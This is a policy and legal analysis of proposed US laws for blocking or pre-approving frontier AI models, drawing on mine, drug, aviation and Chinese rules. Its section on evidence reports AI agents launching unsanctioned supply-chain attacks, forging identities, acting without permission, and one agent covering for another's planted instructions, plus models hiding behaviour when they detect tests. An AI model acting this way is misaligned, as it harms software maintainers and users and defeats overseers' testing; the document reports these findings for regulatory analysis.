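American safety law contains both of the designs that Congress is considering. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close the factory. The inspector warns the employer and the workers, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor go to court. A judge can then order the employer to remove the danger, and can issue a temporary order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. An early version of the bill would have let the Labor Department order shutdowns itself. Congress removed that power after opponents objected to giving officials such control over private businesses, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980).

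The workplace law also lets a worker in danger sue to make the Secretary of Labor go to court if he arbitrarily refuses. Neither Anthropic's draft nor section 8 has a similar safeguard against a Commerce Department that ignores an evaluator.

Mine inspectors, unlike factory inspectors, can order people out of a dangerous workplace without going to a judge first. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, except the people needed to fix it. Congress first gave federal inspectors this power over coal mines in 1952, seven months after an explosion killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois. The operator can challenge the order before a review commission independent of the Labor Department, and then in an appeals court.

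Gas building up in a mine can kill a whole shift before a court can act, which helps explain the difference. Mine inspectors are also specialists who inspect every underground mine at least four times a year, while workplace inspectors cover millions of businesses of every kind. Frontier AI is closer to mining in this respect, because only a few companies train the largest models, and under the FRONTIER Act evaluators would assess the biggest of them at least every six months.

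The comparison is weaker on proof. Two inspectors using the same instrument will get similar methane readings, but the evaluator's and developer's estimates of the chance of an attack involving Model X differ by a factor of twenty, and neither has an instrument that could settle the disagreement. Delay also does less harm when a model is a hosted service, so the case for letting an official act before a court does is strongest when a developer is about to publish weights, or when a model is already acting outside its developer's control.

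Mine law also defines "imminent" more strictly than the FRONTIER Act. It covers only dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix them. Suppose Model X's developer needs three weeks to repair its safeguards. If the evaluator's 2 percent risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack in those three weeks is about 0.1 percent. A mine inspector could hardly order an evacuation on those odds, but under section 8 the Secretary could argue that the risk is "present" and stop the release.

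| Law | Ground for an order | How long it lasts | Earliest ordinary court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | After a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | No limit | Immediately, or after reconsideration |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No limit | Immediately |
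| Mine safety law (in force) | Danger likely to kill or injure before anyone can fix it | Until an inspector finds the danger gone | After the independent commission rules |

Congress could add a similar independent commission to section 8. A developer would still have to obey an order at once, but its first hearing would be before someone the Secretary had not chosen.

### Where the bills stand

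The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties, and LegiScan lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. A statement from its sponsors, reproduced by Capitol Releases, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it still had some flaws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote might be possible in December.

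The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, released a summary of a revised version. The original would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, and from making release depend on an outside certificate or approval meant to reduce catastrophic risk. The revised version would allow state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which adds that she had not released the full text. If that includes stricter state rules on approval before release, a state could adopt its own pre-approval law.

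Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns section 8, so it is unclear whether the emergency power will change. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Neither bill is likely to become law in its present form. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, as the law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Trahan will have a friendlier House, but she will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where Democrats won 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican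 representatives, based on the 259 House seats that Democrats had secured by 1 December.

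## How would a pre-approval regime work?

Under pre-approval, if officials had not yet looked at Model X by day 30, its developer would still have to wait. Two US Senate bills come close to requiring approval. China's filing system requires it in practice, though mainly to control what chatbots say.

### What the law would have to settle

Congress would first have to decide who needs permission and for what. A developer with approval for a hosted service should have to apply again before publishing the weights, because the first decision would have relied on safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove.

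A developer's application would contain test results, a description of the safeguards and a release plan. The agency could run the tests itself, design tests for the developer to run, or rely on a licensed evaluator. If it relied on the developer's results, it would need fewer staff, but it would need a way to check those results, such as access to the model without its safeguards.

The standard for approval could be a ceiling on risk, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Alternatively, a regulator could compare what people can do with the model to what they can already do without it, or weigh the model's risks against its benefits. A ceiling looks the clearest, but Model X would fail this one under the 2 percent estimate of its risk and pass under the 0.1 percent estimate.

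The law also needs a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Under the American drug law of 1938, an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, distrusted the safety data and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell withdrew it in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had done nothing, thalidomide could have gone on sale by default. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and a company now has to wait for the FDA's approval however long it takes.

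An approval can carry conditions, such as vetting customers or keeping the weights private. The agency also needs the power to suspend an approval, since someone may find a new jailbreak after launch. The law has to define which changes to a model require a new application.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

S. 2938, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make release conditional on taking part in government testing but would not require approval. The Secretary of Energy could demand a model's code, training data and weights, but no section of the bill lets him reject the model.

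The Energy Department would have 90 days after the law's enactment to set up the programme for models above the 10^26 threshold. Its testers would try to break each model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect real attackers to use. They would look for loss of control, deception, usefulness as a weapon, and significant harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

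Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. That is close to the bill's text, but a reader could easily think that a model has to pass the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to become an active one. The bill offers some support for this prediction, because the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. But only Congress could adopt that system, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

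The department could still delay a release. The bill doesn't define participation and sets no deadline for the tests. If the Secretary decided that a developer hasn't participated until testing is complete, slow testing could delay a launch, even though a terrible result couldn't block it. He could also keep asking for more material. A developer that released the model without waiting would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, and would have to persuade a court that it had already done enough to count as participating.

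The same fines apply to a developer that refuses to take part, even if it never releases anything, because the duty begins when the developer takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore collect the weights of unreleased models from every leading American developer. That would make the department an obvious target for spies, and the bill has no rules on how it must protect the weights.

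LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no progress by June 2026 after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January, like the House bills. Senator Blackburn's office has drafted a much longer bill that has sections with the same headings, so the idea may return.

### The 2024 Senate bill

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have given an official the power to refuse approval. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

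A new office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary, would have designed an evaluation limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Each developer would have run the evaluation on its own model before release and sent the results to the office with a written notice. The office would have judged these risks against what a person could do without a frontier model.

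The Under Secretary could then have chosen whether to open a review. He would have had 90 days from accepting the notice, and could have prohibited release if he found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. The maximum fine would have been $1 million a day, which is the minimum fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

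A developer that was refused could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, and each could have taken 90 days. A developer that did one and then the other might have waited about nine months from its first notice for a final decision.

Even so, the bill did not quite require approval. It banned the release of models that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but it didn't require developers to wait for his decision. Read literally, it would have let a developer file its results one day and publish the weights the next. The Secretary could probably have closed this gap, since the bill let him set timelines by regulation. The bill also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which arguably excluded models that hadn't been released yet. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it would have defeated the purpose of reviewing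 models before release.

The burden of proof also stayed with the government. If the evidence on Model X had left the Under Secretary undecided, he would have had no grounds to prohibit it.

### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API. Companies that only research a model or use it internally are exempt. The provider of a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Officials can inspect a service after launch and can suspend it if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

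None of this mentions approval, and scholars disagree about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and reached a conclusion closer to Sheehan's. Companies give provincial officials test accounts before launch, and may have to retrain a model several times before the regulator is satisfied. A company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck for a long time. The lawyers contradicted one another on some details and said that the procedure kept changing, so it may work differently now.

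The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out what a company should test. It lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and including discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and gross inaccuracy. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including questions about Chinese history and culture. The standard's predecessor, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), required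 a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

Such tests would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A bank of 2,000 questions might have only 50 on a given political risk, so a model could answer all 50 badly and still score above 90 percent. None of the 31 categories is specifically about biological weapons, although a question about them might fit under national security or illegal content. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could help create such weapons or replicate themselves, but set no test or pass mark for either. The First Amendment would probably stop an American regulator from copying the political tests.

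By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that rely on a filed model had completed a lighter registration with local offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so companies added 497 in the next ten months. In September and October the regulator accepted 133, more than two a day. By comparison, the FDA approved 50 novel drugs in the whole of 2024. The Chinese system can clearly process many models, but we can't judge how strict it is from these totals because the regulator does not publish how many services it turns away or how long they wait.

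A company must also reassess a model in-house after an important update. Officials then don't have to review every version, but they rely on the company to recognise which updates are important.

### How the FDA approves a drug

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company seeking approval. The FDA must refuse an application if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. The company must also show that the drug works, usually through well-controlled clinical trials. The agency then weighs benefits against risks, which is why it approves cancer drugs with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

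The FDA relies mostly on trials that the company runs and pays for, but it gets involved years before the company applies for approval. A company must send the agency its plan before it first tests a drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Testing usually starts with a few dozen volunteers and ends with hundreds or thousands of patients. The application contains data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Inspectors can also visit the clinics and factories.

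For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within 10 months, or six for a priority drug. The clock starts after an initial check, which takes about two months. The company pays a fee of more than $4 million per application, which helps fund the reviewers.

Withdrawing an approval can take longer than granting one. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial found no benefit, but the approval did not end until April 2023. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend it at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. A law on AI models would need both a standard withdrawal procedure and an emergency one.

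### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

For each new airliner design, a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires showing that the design meets detailed standards. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours. Even the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old design, took about five years to certify, from the application in January 2012 to approval in March 2017. The 787, an entirely new design, took about eight years.

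An aircraft manufacturer gives the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) engineering analysis and the results of ground and flight tests. The FAA's engineers review the test plans and witness some of the tests, and its pilots fly the aircraft. But the agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

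Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this software, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Developers could similarly deceive an AI regulator that let them test their own models, as the 2024 Senate bill would have done. The regulator could reduce this risk by repeating some of the tests itself.

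### Where AI models differ

Developers change their models far more often than drug companies change their drugs. The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by how much they could affect its safety or quality. A company needs approval in advance for a major change, but can disclose a minor one in its annual report. It can add a stronger safety warning as soon as it has filed the change, without waiting for approval. An AI law could similarly let a developer tighten a filter immediately. When Anthropic built a new classifier in June to stop the Fable 5 jailbreak, a long wait for approval would only have delayed the fix.

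Retraining is harder to classify because a small amount can undo a model's refusals, while a large amount might only improve its French. The agency could ask for a short set of standard tests after every retraining and require a full application if the results changed. But a developer could also make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to new tools such as software that controls laboratory equipment.

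There is also no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial for a frontier model. Researchers can give a drug to half of a group of patients and count how many recover, but nobody can give a model to terrorists to find out how many attacks follow. Testers have to use substitutes, such as whether the model answers questions about pathogens correctly, and then argue about what the answers imply. Unlike accidental faults, such as a failed sensor on a plane, misuse also involves people who will search for whatever the testers missed.

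When an aircraft has a new feature that the FAA's standards do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the 787's lithium-ion batteries. In January 2013 the batteries on two 787s failed within ten days, and the agency grounded the American fleet of 787s. An AI regulator would have to write special conditions for almost every part of a model, with much less engineering knowledge to draw on.

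Finally, the FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors can prescribe it for others, but a doctor still decides whether the patient should take it. A general-purpose model has no list of uses, and people usually use it without anyone making that kind of decision. A regulator can make the review manageable by testing only for a few dangers, like the five in the 2024 bill. Approval would then mean only that the model had passed the tests for those dangers, although customers might well take it as a sign that the model was safe in general.

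### Model X and the cost of uncertainty

Suppose Congress has passed a full pre-approval law. The agency has 90 days to decide, and may approve a model only if the developer shows that the annual chance of an attack killing more than 50 people is below 1 percent. The developer of Model X applies on day 0 and must include the evaluator's report.

The model stays unreleased after day 30. The developer can use the time to show that its safeguards resist more kinds of attack, but it can't measure how many people would try to build a weapon. If the agency still can't tell on day 90 which estimate is closer to the truth, it has to refuse approval. A court would have denied Commerce's request for an injunction because of the same doubt.

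The developer and its customers therefore bear the burden of the uncertainty. The developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, and its customers wait longer for a better product. The delay spares the public a risk of one in 1,000 if the developer's estimate was right, or one in 50 if the evaluator's was.

The weaker regimes would leave more of that risk with the public. The table applies to a developer that has filed everything required by day 0.

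| Regime | What the developer needs before release | Could it release Model X on day 30? | If officials remain unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | To take part in testing and hand over what officials request | Yes, unless the department insists on finishing its tests | The developer may release |
| 2024 Senate bill | To run the evaluation and give notice | Yes, unless the Under Secretary has prohibited it | The developer may release |
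| China's system, for a public service there | A filing that officials have accepted | Only if they have accepted it by then | They can keep asking for changes |
| Full pre-approval | Approval | Only if the agency decides early | The agency must refuse |

The rule on missed deadlines can defeat the purpose of the review. If applications are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed agency could let Model X through on day 90 without anyone having judged it safe. If they are refused automatically, the same delay could keep a harmless model off the market.

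The agency could approve a release with conditions. For example, it could approve Model X as a hosted service, require the developer to block detailed questions about pathogens except from laboratories whose identity the developer has checked, and review the decision after six months. The developer would get most of its revenue, and both sides would have some evidence from the record of blocked requests about how many people try to misuse the model. For an open-weight release, the agency would have to make a final decision without that evidence.

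## What evidence would justify blocking a model?

A judge or official deciding whether to block Model X before day 30 will have the evaluator's report and the developer's reply, but no actual attack to cite. Whether that evidence is enough depends on the statute's wording and on how much test results can prove about what people will do with the model.

### Where the 50 people and $1 billion come from

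The 50-person and $1 billion figures in Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act come from California's SB 53. The Californian definition, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has the same "foreseeable and material risk" wording as the House bill. In the statement thezvi reproduced, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic wrote that the company took its threshold directly from California law.

In SB 53, the definition determines which dangers a developer must assess and write about. A high threshold spares developers from doing this for minor risks. Under a law that allows blocking, the government would have to prove, among other things, that the danger meets the same threshold.

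The U.S. House of Representatives bill also changed the list of ways the harm can occur. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step does not count. The House bill adds help with a "cyber weapon", which could include such an attack. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention biological weapons but not chemical ones, so help with a chemical weapon may not count under it.

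All these definitions leave out many harms. In SB 53 and the House bill, the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped with ten separate poisonings, each killing 20 people, would not qualify. Mass surveillance and election manipulation do not count unless they also cause deaths, injuries or property damage. Some very large economic losses may not count either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion. If an AI model caused a similar outage, its developer could argue that cancelled flights and lost sales are not damage to property. The House bill expressly excludes falls in share prices.

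### What "imminent" means

Anthropic's draft requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. The FRONTIER Act requires it to be foreseeable, material and "present or impending". Foreseeability should rarely be in dispute, since an evaluator's written warning makes a danger foreseeable.

"Material" is less clear. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court borrowed that approach, a small chance of a very large harm could be material, but the evaluator would have to estimate the size of the harm. A 2 percent annual chance of 51 deaths is about one expected death a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little under $14 million when it assesses safety rules, and a large developer could lose more than that from a day's delay.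 A 2 percent annual chance of 100,000 deaths is 2,000 expected deaths a year, which makes a much stronger case for blocking the model.

The law firm Baker Botts paraphrases "imminent" in Anthropic's draft as "near-term". If that means the attack itself must be near, Commerce would lose on Model X. Lower courts have developed the reading in *Meghrig*, the hazardous-waste case, that is more favourable to Commerce. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a case about mercury in a river, the federal appeals court in Boston said that the threat must be near, but the harm can come later. Its example was a carcinogen released today that might cause cancer in twenty years. Publishing the weights of Model X could create the same kind of threat.

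Under *Meghrig*, the threat must also still exist. The restaurant company KFC lost because it had removed the contaminated soil about three years before it sued, so no threat remained. A developer that repaired its safeguards before the hearing could likewise argue that its model no longer posed a threat.

A court can find a danger serious without finding it imminent. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining company was dumping waste rock into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Nobody could calculate the chance that the fibres would cause cancer. A trial judge closed the plant immediately, but the appeals court suspended his order within days. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court ruled that the danger justified precautions but was not imminent, and gave the company reasonable time to stop the dumping. A judge could likewise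 let a developer offer Model X as a hosted service while it improved the safeguards by a deadline, but this compromise would not work if the weights were published.

Pesticide law treats the timing of a harm and its probability as separate questions. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a hazard is "imminent" if there is a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that full proceedings would take, even if there is no crisis. Model X would probably meet the timing requirement but not the probability requirement.

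Anthropic has proposed tests that omit the word "imminent", including the one in its June framework. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting regulators block any release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Test | Would a 2 percent yearly risk from Model X qualify? |
|---|---|
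| Anthropic's draft, if the attack must be near | No |
| Anthropic's draft, if the threat must be near | Perhaps, once release is close |
| FRONTIER Act, read literally | Probably, if 2 percent is "material" |
| FRONTIER Act, if "imminent" requires urgency | Perhaps, if the developer is about to publish the weights |
| "Imminent hazard" in pesticide law | Probably not, because the attack is too unlikely |
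| Amodei's "unacceptable risk" | If the regulator thinks so |

The developer's estimate of 0.1 percent would be harder to call material, though the government could still argue that it is if the possible death toll were large enough.

### Evidence from simulated attacks

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that others will install. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Nobody had asked the model to attack the targets, which were outside the scope of its task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain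 attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

OpenAI's system card describes independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and sometimes continued after asking for permission and getting no answer, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security company Socket. Socket notes that OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention these findings.

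These results are good evidence that Astra can complete an attack against simulated targets and will sometimes do so unprompted. They are much weaker evidence that it would cause catastrophic damage. A supply-chain attack can do more than $1 billion in damage. The NotPetya malware, which spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, did about $10 billion, by a White House estimate. But most such attacks do far less. The 29.2 percent rate also comes from a scenario designed to reveal the behaviour, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

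The case for imminence is stronger here than with Model X, because an attack by a model that acts unprompted doesn't depend on a terrorist finding the model first. A popular hosted model also runs many sessions at once, so if even a small fraction of them resembled AISI's scenario, the first attack could come on the day of release.

An earlier incident suggests that this behaviour is not limited to simulations. In July, AISI ran seven models through two simulated networks, for 122 runs. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, and that some agents attacked real targets. One agent tried to add hidden instructions to an open-source project while a second pretended to have reviewed the code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents. A judge might give these attacks more weight than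 simulated ones, although AISI had removed a safeguard that ordinary customers would face.

### Evidence from a biology laboratory

The closest evidence for a danger like Model X's is a randomised trial of people with no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

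Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but even that difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

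Model X's developer could fairly cite this trial as evidence that a model can answer biology questions well without making a novice much more capable in a laboratory. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested only mid-2025 models and people without training. A biology graduate using a late-2026 model might benefit much more, or might already know what the model would tell them.

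The trial does not directly measure how likely an attack is or when one might happen, because it began with people who had agreed to do the work. It also took a summer to run, and the results appeared about six months later. Nobody could repeat it for Model X in 30 days, so a court would have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests.

### How tests can mislead

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that hides bad behaviour when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that realises its targets are simulated might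 attack them more freely than it would attack real ones, and so look more dangerous than it is.

Tests run with a model's safeguards turned off measure what the underlying model can do. They are the right tests for an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. For a hosted service, they overstate the danger if the developer's filters work, so the government would also need tests with the filters on, run by people trying hard to get past them.

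Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers may have little time with the model, write poor prompts or lack the right software tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting and tool use, most of which improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An attacker who discovers such a technique after release may get more out of the model than the testers did.

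If half the participants in a test succeed with a model's help, a court needs a comparison group to know how many would have succeeded without it. The comparison also matters legally under the House bill, which counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available". The bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". If a rival's open-weight model already gives the same help as Model X, the developer could call that help publicly available. The government could reply that Congress did not want the availability of one dangerous model to justify releasing another. The drafters should settle whether help from other models counts as publicly available, because Anthropic relied on a similar comparison in June, when it showed that other models could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit.

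Some critics doubt that existing tests can support a decision to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations in one proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not exist yet. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They fear that case-by-case review would give dangerous companies a stamp of approval. Their objection also applies to a developer's claim that its model is safe. If the tests are unreliable, a court has less reason to trust either side, so the party with the burden of proof loses.

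### Who would testify

The evaluator measured only one part of the 2 percent estimate. Suppose she expects ten groups a year to try to build a weapon with Model X, a 20 percent chance that each gets past the safeguards, and a 1 percent chance that the model's help then leads to a successful attack. Multiplying these gives 2 percent. The developer might assume five groups, a 10 percent chance and a 0.2 percent chance, which gives 0.1 percent. Modest differences in the three assumptions, by factors of two, two and five, multiply to a twentyfold gap.

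The government would need a different witness for each number. The evaluator's staff could testify about the safeguards, microbiologists about the remaining laboratory work, and intelligence analysts about how many groups might try. The government could also call the developer's own employees, who may have seen test results that the company did not emphasise.

In a federal trial, an expert's opinion must rest on reliable methods. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The developer would have little chance of excluding a documented jailbreak, but could attack the 2 percent figure on this ground. Judges usually apply the evidence rules less strictly at a preliminary-injunction hearing, and the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" test for a departmental hearing is even less strict. The same report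 might therefore support an emergency order but not be enough at trial.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest. An evaluator with a reputation for alarming reports can expect to lose future work, even if her fee does not depend on the result.

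Evidence from another industry suggests this worry is justified. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit.

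Neither the draft nor the House bill includes random assignment or a central fund. The draft would only require evaluators to register. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his comments. Cimino has said Anthropic is considering ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

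Under the House bill, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It can lose the licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Victims of an attack could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, but missing a danger could still end its business, so it would have a reason to warn when in doubt. A developer's lawyer would surely tell the judge that this incentive had led the evaluator to exaggerate Model X's risk.

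### Can the government meet the threshold before anyone is hurt?

Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter AI rules, calls the standard in Anthropic's draft an "absurdly high bar". By his account, which Zvi also reproduces, the Commerce Department would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would give that explanation no deference. Under the draft, the judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, but there is no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

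thezvi uses the Hugging Face breach as a test case. It killed nobody and did nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so the blog concludes that it would not have triggered anything. This goes a little too far, because both bills concern the risk of a future catastrophe. Commerce could present the breach as evidence of what a similar group of agents might do to a hospital network. But it would then have to prove the chain of events from one to the other, and under Anthropic's draft it would have to prove that the danger was imminent as well. In practice, the clearest proof might be an attack that had already happened.

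The argument against a lower standard is that officials can abuse it. Bullock, who prefers the FRONTIER Act, accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power if they distrust the executive branch. The June order against Anthropic makes that concern concrete. It worried other developers and their customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Under an open-ended test such as "unacceptable risk", an official could block a model he disliked and approve a similar one from a company he favoured.

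Cimino agrees that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Congress could lower it by setting a numerical limit itself, rather than leaving the choice to officials. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed such a limit for industrial accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under its proposal, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if the estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02 percent.

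Model X would exceed that limit on either estimate. The evaluator's is 100 times the limit and the developer's is five times, so the judge would not have to decide which was right. However, both estimates depend on guesses about a few unknown attackers, whereas engineers can base estimates for a chemical plant partly on records of failed valves and past fires. A developer that knew the limit in advance would also have a strong incentive to hire an expert who put the risk at 0.01 percent. Congress would therefore have to require every company to use the same published method, with the same assumptions about attackers.

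## On what grounds could a company challenge an order in federal court?

A developer that thinks the government's evidence is too weak must first find a court with the power to hear the case. It would then argue that the agency lacked the power to issue the order, gave inadequate reasons, or followed an unfair procedure. Three lawsuits in 2026 raised such arguments, one over the June export controls and two over Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. None has produced a ruling on the government's power to block a release.

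### Getting into court

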